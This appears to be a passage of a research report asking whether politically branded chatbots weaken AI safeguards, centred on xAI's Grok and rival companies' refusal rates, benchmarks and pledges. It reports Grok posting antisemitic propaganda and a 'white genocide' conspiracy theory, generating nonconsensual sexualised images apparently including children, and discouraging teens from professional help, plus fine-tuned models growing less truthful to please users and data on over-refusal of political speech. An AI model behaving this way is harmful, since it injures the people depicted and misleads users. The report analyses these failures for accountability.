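| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
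| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. Most of the other increases were around a percentage point or less, and Llama became more accurate on social media while also gaining approval. The direction was still fairly consistent, with rates rising in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all the harms measured, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

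In a test of Llama's sales pitches, human participants, like the simulated ones, preferred the trained model's version, choosing it in 56% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou also report that falsehoods increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. A brief instruction to be accurate may therefore be poor protection against falsehoods if a company also rewards its model for pleasing partisans.

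This experiment is relevant to the race to the bottom because competing for approval made the models less honest as a side effect. But the models had no political brand, and they wrote advertisements, campaign messages and posts instead of answering users' requests. El and Zou measured what the models said, so their results can't show whether the models would also have become more willing to help with fraud or weapons.

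### The missing experiment

Wachter and colleagues came closest to testing the question directly. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to be liberal or conservative and asked each version about 105 political statements. The original model avoided taking a position 93% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the liberal version and 1.7% for the conservative one. In a small Llama model, avoidance fell from 55% to 4% in the liberal version and 13% in the conservative one. Training in either direction greatly reduced avoidance of political questions, but every test item was political, so the study did not measure whether the models still refused harmful requests.

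Two other studies also changed models' political answers without testing whether the models' other safeguards weakened. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado fine-tuned models to take chosen political positions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) pushed models toward conservative or liberal answers and counted refusals only on the political test itself.

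An experiment to settle the question would not be especially difficult. Researchers would fine-tune four versions of one model: conservative, liberal, politically balanced and non-political, the last trained on a subject such as gardening. The training examples would match in number, length, format and tone. The gardening version is essential because Cao and colleagues found that harmless data can weaken refusals by itself. It would also need a political test, because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks can move a model's score on political quizzes.

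The researchers would give every version the same requests before and after training, and count harm refusals, political refusals and over-refusals separately. A single total is not enough, because in *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models help spread political claims, some Chinese models scored well partly by refusing politically sensitive material, whether or not it was harmful. The harm tests could start from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, with about 400 test items for each. For four of them, the right response is to refuse or give a safe answer.

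Each version would also need many training runs. In Cao and colleagues' study, three runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 points in harmful compliance, and sometimes by as much as 26. If runs usually fall within about 3 points of their average, researchers could use ten runs per version to detect a difference of roughly 4 points between the conservative version and the gardening one. They could then repeat the test with a system prompt in place of fine-tuning, and again after the safety tuning that a careful company would do before release.

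If refusals of harmful requests fell no more in the political versions than in the gardening version, the cause would be fine-tuning in general, and a company changing its chatbot's politics would need only the precautions that any fine-tuning requires. If refusals fell more in the conservative version than in the liberal one, that would support the argument that safety training has a left-leaning component. If safety tuning restored the refusals without undoing the politics, a company that released a politically branded chatbot with weak safeguards could no longer claim that the weakness was technically unavoidable.

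## Grok: what happened to safeguards at the company that sold political difference

xAI has changed Grok's politics several times since 2023, and Grok's safeguards have failed several times over the same period. That makes Grok the closest thing to a real-world test of whether political branding weakens safeguards. It is a messy test, because xAI also had an owner with strong opinions, a tiny safety staff and far fewer users than ChatGPT, and any of these could have caused the failures. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

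### The political incidents

Musk marketed Grok as "anti-woke" from its launch in 2023, according to Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*. Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group, and opposes the government's use of Grok. Grok gained image generation in August 2024 and soon produced violent, explicit and nonconsensual sexual images. The following February, Musk invited users to share their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post". (NSFW, or "not safe for work", usually means sexual.)

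Also in February 2025, users discovered that someone had changed Grok's system prompt to stop it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that xAI reversed the change and blamed a former OpenAI employee who, xAI said, had not yet absorbed its culture. The change made Grok less frank, so xAI's promise of frankness gave the company no reason to make it.

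For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. One user who asked about a baseball player's salary got an explanation of the supposed genocide and an anti-apartheid song. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. xAI did not say who made the change. Platformer notes that Musk, who is from South Africa, often shares claims that white people there face disproportionate violence.

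The replies spread a conspiracy theory, but they don't show that Grok had become more willing to help with dangerous requests. xAI's review process was the safeguard that failed, since someone had rewritten the public chatbot's instructions without approval. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks on changes to them and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The company had also just missed its own deadline for a final AI safety framework.

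Two months later, a political change did much more damage. Musk had complained of a "center-left bias" in Grok, and xAI updated the chatbot to correct this, instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic propaganda and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*.

This is the clearest known case of a political change weakening a safeguard. Companies and their critics disagree about some rules on hateful content, but hardly anyone thinks a chatbot needs to praise Nazism to be free of liberal bias. The incident partly meets the first test for a race to the bottom, which is whether a company weakened its safeguards because of its brand. It is unclear whether Grok also became more likely to help with fraud or weapons, because nobody seems to have measured how often it refused harmful requests before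 and after the update.

xAI's control over Grok's politics was also imprecise. In the New York Times analysis that found the July version further to the right on more than half of the questions, about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, as FlowingData notes. A company that can't reliably move a chatbot's politics in one direction is unlikely to know what else its changes will affect.

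### New rules on sexual content

xAI was also loosening its rules on sexual material in 2025. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation published in February 2026, describe how this happened. xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. In spring 2025, the company asked the staff who help train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". By that summer, staff working on the image generator could label AI-made nudes, and a team working on speech recognition regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

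Musk left government in May and began spending much more time at xAI. He repeatedly promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok, in meetings. Within weeks, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. xAI instructed Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. The instructions for another companion called for a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now". These instructions are about keeping people talking, and the ones the Post published have nothing to do with politics.

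xAI had few people in a position to object. For most of 2025, its AI safety team had two or three members, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. That team worked on major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size is only indirect evidence about image safety. Much of the other safety work fell to a few senior leaders, and three of them announced their departures in early December.

X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X usually screened for child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal ones, but a newly edited photograph would not match anything in it.

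### The images of December 2025 and January 2026

In December 2025, xAI built its image editor into X. Any user could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask it to change the person's clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests for sexualised images soon averaged nearly 6,700 an hour, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Musk appeared to encourage the trend in posts on X.

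The most widely cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the group took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had generated. From this it estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The first figure implies about 13,000 sexualised images in the sample, so chance is unlikely to have distorted it much. The figure for children implies only about 100, so chance alone could make it roughly a fifth too high or too low.

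X and xAI together sent the US clearinghouse 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation in December and 220,234 in January. Oregon, which is suing the companies, treats the increase as evidence of weak safeguards. Weak safeguards probably explain some of the increase, but a company also files more reports when it looks harder for abuse.

xAI restricted the tool in stages. On January 9, it limited image generation to paying users. Virginia, which sued on the same day as Oregon, argues that this "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). On January 14, X said it had stopped the Grok account there from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. A wider block on creating such images applied only in places where they were illegal, and the Post found that US users could still make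 them in the Grok app. Common Sense Media still found it relatively easy to get revealing deepfakes on January 15, with a free account.

Musk said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, because its operating principle was to obey the laws of each country or state. He said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and blamed unexpected results on users who hacked its prompts. With adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States, roughly what an R-rated film can show.

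Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws on November 23, 2026. Virginia says Grok's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Oregon says xAI did too little testing before release and lacked adequate filters, outside evaluations and monitoring of the tricks users shared. Rankin reports that both complaints draw heavily on journalists' investigations, so they do not independently confirm the Post's findings.

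In its reply, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also said classifiers now screen every prompt and check every image. Both this and Oregon's account could be true if xAI added or strengthened the classifiers after the scandal. The company did not use the reply to defend the images as free expression or to describe the missing filters as a stand against "woke" rivals. Such a defence would have been much stronger evidence that the political brand was responsible.

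xAI did not give up its political brand after the scandal. Its "non-woke" campaign for Grok 4.20 was under way by March 2026. The examples in the campaign were political opinions, and by then the company had tightened its rules on editing photographs. So even at xAI, political frankness and image safeguards could move in different directions.

### How good the inside evidence is

The Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained documents, including the waiver and the companions' instructions. The documents are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or resentment. The accounts of the safety team's size and of the warnings at X each come from two people. One former worker estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone, but this is an impression based on the requests that person saw. Musk and xAI did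 not respond to the Post's detailed questions.

The evidence about Musk's motives is weaker. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarises a report in The Verge, in which a former employee said that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model and regarded safety measures as censorship. If true, this would link the political brand directly to the missing safeguards, because Musk would have treated both political refusals and harm refusals as censorship. But the source is anonymous and was probably exaggerating when they claimed in the same interview that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Musk said that some of the recent departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

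Ashley St. Clair, a writer who was the subject of some of the sexualised images, told the Post that Musk often messaged engineers to make Grok more "based", an online term for being unafraid of liberal disapproval. She is in a custody dispute with Musk, so her account calls for caution, but it fits his public posts.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has made the most detailed complaint by a named employee. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leadership. His warnings included the risk that Grok would spread discrimination or information about weapons, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). If a court accepts his account, it would indicate that xAI's neglect of safety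 went beyond sexual images and began before the image editor reached X. Kim sued in June 2026, after the scandal, and stands to gain if he wins.

Outside tests support the more general complaint that Grok's safeguards were weak. Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Grok responded appropriately only to the most explicit statements about self-harm, and it sometimes discouraged users from seeking professional help. Even in "Kids Mode" it gave detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. The testers used no sophisticated tricks. They also found that the Grok account on X had looser content rules than the app, even though its posts could go viral.

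### Whether loosening paid

Grok's AI features grew from about 89 million monthly users at the end of 2025 to 117 million on March 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). This 31% rise came in the quarter that began at the height of the image scandal. Worldwide app downloads averaged 72% more per day from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December, and Grok climbed from dozens of places below ChatGPT on Apple's chart into the top ten.

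Musk boasted about the rankings and credited Grok's "up-to-the-second information". Some of the new users surely came to make sexual images, but others may have come because Grok was in the news or xAI had just released a new model. The user figures also include people who use Grok inside X, where xAI had just added an image editor for a huge existing audience. The editor would have raised the count even if it had refused every request to undress someone.

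Usage after xAI tightened its rules is more informative. Grok had more users at the end of March than at the start of January, but use should have fallen after the restrictions if undressing strangers had been the main attraction. Either most of the new users wanted something else, or the restrictions were too weak to drive them away. The mid-January tests make the second explanation hard to rule out.

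The gains may not have lasted. SpaceX acknowledged "periods of decreased Grok app downloads and user activity" in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before it sold shares to the public. The company listed rivals' new models, its own product cycles and changes in user behaviour as possible causes. It gave no dates or sizes for the falls, so it is unclear whether users left because of the scandal, the restrictions or something else.

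There is also no reliable figure for how much of Grok's use is sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates imply that about 65% of the images in the 11 days it studied were sexualised. That figure comes from the peak of a viral trend and excludes text use, so it doesn't show what share of Grok's users came for sexual content or how Grok is used in a normal month.

The second test for a race to the bottom is whether the company gained users by weakening its safeguards. xAI gained users while its safeguards were weak, and probably gained some because they were weak. But the evidence isn't enough to separate those users from people who would have come anyway. Grok was still the main assistant of only about 2% of American users in June.

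### What it cost

PC Gamer quotes SpaceX telling investors that Grok had modes designed to give "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", including a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. The company listed nonconsensual imagery, lawsuits, and a backlash from users or advertisers among the possible results. The warning shows that management knew what the modes could produce and kept them. It doesn't prove that SpaceX expected large losses, because companies have to disclose such risks before a share sale.

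SpaceX had set aside about $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Only part of that was for complaints about sexualised images, so the company had reserved less than the total for them, though they could eventually cost more than $530 million.

Several people who say that Grok made sexual images of them are suing on behalf of large groups. Bloomberg's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes a woman who wants to represent everyone in the country in the same position. Bloomberg asked xAI for comment and received an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies". The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed another case on behalf of children, alleging that xAI marketed its "Spicy Mode" to attract users. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer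 law. It would have to prove 212,000 violations to reach $530 million, and the court has not yet decided what counts as a violation.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and California, Britain and the European Commission opened investigations. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3, and Ireland's data protection regulator began an inquiry later that month. SpaceX warned that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores for breaking content rules, which would be far more serious for Grok than a fine.

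SpaceX can afford to be sued regularly over Grok, because these costs look small beside its other income from AI. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Grok contributed, but so did computing leases and the purchase of Cursor, a coding tool. Anthropic alone had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. One month's payment is more than twice the litigation reserve, and a full quarter's payments would come to about half of the $7.6 billion.

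Government customers have shown less interest in Grok. Gizmodo cites a Reuters review of more than 400 federal uses of AI in 2025 with a named supplier, of which 234 involved OpenAI and three involved xAI. That is a poor result for a company whose politics suited the administration, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the image scandal, which happened mostly after the period the records cover. Agencies may also have preferred OpenAI for other reasons, such as better products or earlier contracts.

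### Four explanations

xAI's safeguards may have been weak because of its political brand, its pursuit of engagement, Musk's own convictions or its position behind its rivals. These explanations overlap, and the best one for Grok's antisemitic posts is not the best one for the images.

If the political brand were the main cause, we would expect xAI to have weakened the safeguards that annoyed its political customers. The July 2025 update fits that pattern well, but the sexual images do not. Conservatives who dislike a chatbot's opinions on immigration have no obvious reason to want pornography from it, and many want stricter limits on such material. xAI had also sold Grok as "anti-woke" for about two years before it changed its rules for staff on sexual material, so the brand alone can't explain the timing.

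But xAI always sold permissiveness as well as conservatism, and it used similar language for both. In 2023 Grok would answer "spicy questions", and by 2025 it had a "Spicy" mode that turned images into sexualised video clips. Oregon alleges that xAI offered this mode partly to distinguish Grok from competitors.

The pursuit of engagement explains the sexual content better. The new measure of time spent, the jealous companion characters and the looser rules for training data all appeared within a few months in 2025. When the images caused a scandal, xAI first restricted the tool to paying users. But engagement can't explain the "white genocide" replies, because users who asked about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary, weren't looking for answers about South Africa.

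Musk's convictions explain the political incidents best. The February change protected him from criticism, the May replies echoed claims he shares, and the July update followed his complaint about bias. xAI has not said that Musk ordered the May change, and someone trying to please him could have made it without being asked. As for the images, Musk's promise to obey each country's laws suggests he believes a chatbot should do whatever is legal. That would explain why X's wider block applied only in the places that required it.

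Musk does set these convictions aside when enough money is involved. He had called Anthropic "evil" and said it "hates Western Civilization", but then agreed to rent it computing power for about $15 billion a year. If customers or regulators had made weak image safeguards as expensive as refusing that deal, he would probably have strengthened the safeguards sooner.

xAI's position behind its rivals helps explain the urgency. Grok's low place in the app rankings was a sore point for Musk, and former employees told The Verge that the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase". Virginia makes the same argument when it says that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product". But Anthropic also had far fewer consumer users than OpenAI in early 2026, and it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than loosen its limits. A company that is behind has a reason to take risks, but its leaders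 still choose which ones.

The most likely explanation for the sexualised images is that xAI wanted more users and was far behind ChatGPT, its owner disliked restrictions, and its safety staff was too small to resist. The political brand probably made it easier to allow the images by turning permissiveness into a selling point, but xAI might well have allowed them without it. Politics was the direct cause of the antisemitic posts, whether Musk was acting on conviction or protecting the brand.

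Internal messages could change this assessment. The brand deserves much more of the blame if managers argued that image filters would betray Grok's "anti-woke" promise, and less if they discussed only downloads and time spent. Virginia and Oregon could obtain such messages if their cases go forward, but both cases were unresolved on December 2, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

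## Whether rival companies loosened their safeguards

There is little sign that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta weakened their safeguards against harm to keep up with a politically branded chatbot, though they had a reason to refuse less if Grok was winning users that way. Some of them have become more willing to write about contested politics since 2024. The evidence on harm is incomplete because testers seldom put the same harmful requests to several generations of one company's models. Most harm tests compare companies at a single moment, so they can show whether rivals are now close to Grok but not whether they used to be stricter.

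### Refusals of contested speech

The best record of political refusals over time comes from SpeechMap, a volunteer project that asks models to help with controversial speech, such as satire, protest and unpopular moral arguments. In April 2025, about a year and a half after Grok's launch, Grok 3 completed 96.2% of these requests, compared with an average of 71.3%, according to All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test*. Models from OpenAI, Grok's largest rival, had become less permissive over time, particularly on political requests, and the GPT-4.1 series reversed only part of that change.

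SpeechMap later began ranking companies, giving most weight to their newest models. xAI came first of 19, the French company Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th. In an update after the release of Grok 4.20, Google had risen to fourth and Mistral had passed xAI, but Anthropic was still near the bottom. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning mode off, completed only 29% of the requests.

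The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, also found that refusals to generate controversial content had declined since 2024. It ranked Grok 4 as the most open model, followed by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with Mistral's model sixth. The two rankings agree only that xAI is at or near the top. They disagree sharply about OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, probably because the requests differed and because SpeechMap averages several of each company's models.

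SpeechMap's scores also depend on an AI judge. To save money, the project replaced GPT-4o as the judge with Grok-4.1-fast, a model made by one of the companies it ranks. The average completion rate barely changed, but Anthropic's index fell from 42.9 to 39.3. Before the switch, SpeechMap found that most candidate judges disagreed with GPT-4o on slightly more than one answer in five.

At least one company has responded to SpeechMap's ranking. When Grok 4 Fast scored about 78%, xAI changed the system prompt to reduce refusals and asked for a new test, in which the model's two versions scored 94% and 98%. SpeechMap called this its first major success. However, SpeechMap doesn't measure how often models refuse harmful requests, and a general instruction to refuse less can reduce those refusals too. Grok 4.20, which xAI advertised as the only "non-woke" AI, scored 98.2% with reasoning and 62.6%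 without it.

A company can evidently be as permissive as xAI about contested speech without political branding, which complicates the argument that such branding drives permissiveness. Mistral has no political brand comparable to xAI's, yet its Mistral 3 Large model scored 98.1%, and SpeechMap says the company has released lightly censored models since its earliest days.

Many political refusals also remain. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, partly by asking for flyers and poems that criticised governments. On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. If these companies were competing to match Grok's frankness, the 34% figure should be much lower.

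### OpenAI's plan for adult content

The clearest case of a rival planning to loosen its rules came in October 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and, according to TechSpot, stressed that the new mode wouldn't turn ChatGPT into a porn generator.

xAI had released its flirtatious companion Ani only a few months earlier, so OpenAI may have been responding to Grok. If so, it was responding to Grok's sexual content and not its politics. Fortune (2025) quoted a more general commercial explanation, that OpenAI was still trying to operate "somewhat like a social media company". Written erotica for an adult who asks for it is also very different from a sexual image of a classmate. The main danger was that children would get past the age check. The investor Mark Cuban predicted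 that the plan would "backfire hard" because parents wouldn't trust OpenAI's age filters.

OpenAI delayed the mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Critics inside and outside the company feared that it would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual material. One adviser warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

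Competition also contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve its adult mode, pushing the company towards caution. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) reports that OpenAI was concentrating on its core products because Anthropic and Google were becoming stronger rivals. Grok had climbed into the top ten of Apple's app chart in January, during its image scandal, so this was an obvious time to launch the adult mode if OpenAI had wanted to copy Grok's permissiveness.

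### How rivals score on harm

Stanford's HELM project runs the same safety tests on models from many companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, collected the results in November 2025, two years after Grok's launch. HarmBench tests whether a model resists harmful requests, and AIR-Bench covers a wider range of risks. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

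| Model | HarmBench | AIR-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

None of the four large rivals was nearly as harmful as Grok. GPT-5 matched Grok on XSTest, so its stricter safeguards don't seem to have made it much worse at handling harmless requests. This weakens the commercial case for copying Grok. GPT-5 was also the second most open model in The Future of Free Speech's ranking, which makes it the best example of a model that discusses contested politics fairly freely and still refuses harmful requests.

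Low scores are not closely tied to political branding. DeepSeek did almost as badly as Grok without marketing itself as an opponent of "woke" AI. Google's results were middling, although Gemini nearly always gave both sides in the Washington Post's political test. Llama 4 did no better than Gemini on HarmBench after Meta cut its political refusals, but without comparable scores for earlier Llama models, it is impossible to tell whether that change contributed.

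The gaps were still there in 2026. In July, the research group FAR.AI tested how well four leading models resisted attackers seeking help with weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while xAI's and Google's did not, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers some November releases, a single attempt to get past the safeguards on chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%.

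The Future of Life Institute also grades companies on their wider safety practices. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth of eight in the December 2025 edition, with a grade in the D range. By July 2026, it had fallen to seventh of nine, with an F. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places, with grades of C+ or C in both editions, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

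These grades are fairly weak evidence of what a chatbot will refuse. Seven reviewers assessed 37 indicators, many of them about governance and published policies, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model behaves. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, which probably lowered its grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the reviewers include prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Even so, the ratings show no sign of a decline at the leading companies like the one at xAI.

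### Weaker pledges and stricter releases

The leading companies weakened one important kind of safeguard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This looks like a race to the bottom, since each company is less willing to stop while others continue. But the companies are competing over how capable their models are, and a pledge to pause doesn't affect how a chatbot answers questions about abortion or taxes.

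The same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Government demand is a more likely cause than Grok's popularity with consumers, and the shift began before Trump's order on "woke AI".

Over the same period, companies tightened their safeguards on the most dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra protections because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model's abilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

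Anthropic went further in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable.

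Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay, but Anthropic was under pressure from safety advocates at the time. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of how investors react to caution.

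The table summarises the changes at the four large rivals.

| Company | Type of request | Direction of change | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Contested politics | Stricter, then partly reversed | By April 2025 | All Global News |
| OpenAI | Sexual content | Loosening announced, then shelved | October 2025 to March 2026 | The Next Web |
| OpenAI | Weapons and cyberattacks | Stricter at first release, then opened to the public | July 2026 | Hiscott and colleagues |
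| Anthropic | Contested politics | Little change in rank | By 2026 | SpeechMap |
| Anthropic | Weapons and cyberattacks | Stricter: general release paused | November 2026 | Johnson |
| Google | Contested politics | Looser: from seventh to fourth in the ranking | By 2026 | SpeechMap |
| Google | Weapons and cyberattacks | Unclear: weaker than OpenAI, but no earlier figures | November 2026 | Gray Swan |
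| Meta | Contested politics | Looser: refusals fell from 7% to under 2% | April 2025 | Meta's own figures |
| All four | Self-harm | Unclear: high scores, but no earlier figures | November 2025 | Future of Life Institute |

The self-harm row comes from SimpleSafetyTests, a short set of plainly dangerous requests, some of them about suicide. The four rivals scored between 0.97 and 1.00, and Grok scored 0.92. The test would miss a chatbot that handles a direct question well but fails a distressed user over a long conversation. There is also no good before-and-after evidence on sexual content at Anthropic, Google or Meta.

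### Whether political competition caused any of this

Political competition plausibly explains only the changes in political refusals. When Meta announced that Llama 4 refused fewer political prompts, it compared the model's political lean with Grok's. OpenAI began to emphasise "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office, so it may have been responding to the new administration as much as to xAI.

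The changes in harm safeguards have other explanations. OpenAI presented its adult mode as a matter of users' freedom and shelved it over possible harm and the need to focus. Companies added protections against weapons and hacking because their models had become more capable. The weaker pause pledges reflect general competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also blames competition for a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives".

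Other experts share this concern about general competition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, and the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The study's definition of this risk, a race for "strategic or economic advantage", doesn't single out political branding.

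The companies' stated reasons deserve some suspicion, since no company would announce that it had weakened a weapons filter to compete with Grok. But the test scores and the timing of OpenAI's retreat are consistent with those reasons.

A less comforting explanation is that Grok was too small to provoke a response. Only about 2% of American users relied mainly on Grok, so OpenAI had little reason to take risks to win them back. The third test for a race to the bottom has therefore not been met so far, but the evidence comes only from competition with a weak rival. Companies might behave differently if a permissive chatbot took a fifth of the market.

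### What discourages copying

Business customers are one restraint on loosening safeguards, because a chatbot's failures embarrass the companies that build products on it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering similar harmless ones. Industry partners helped choose the harms of most concern, and the index launched alongside a list of business risks developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. The index deliberately leaves out ideological preference, as a matter of judgement. Buyers can therefore compare models on harm without considering their politics, although the score doesn't yet cover sexual images of real people.

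Employees are another restraint. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that commercial pressure towards the bottom is "very real". Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but part of it is supported by OpenAI's decision to retreat from erotica after staff, advisers and investors all objected.

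xAI faces lawsuits and the threat of removal from app stores, which also discourage rivals from copying it. The risk grows with the number of users. ChatGPT has roughly ten times as many users as Grok's AI features had in March 2026, so the same weak filter could produce far more victims and legal claims.

### What the state laws cover

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such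 a company's annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

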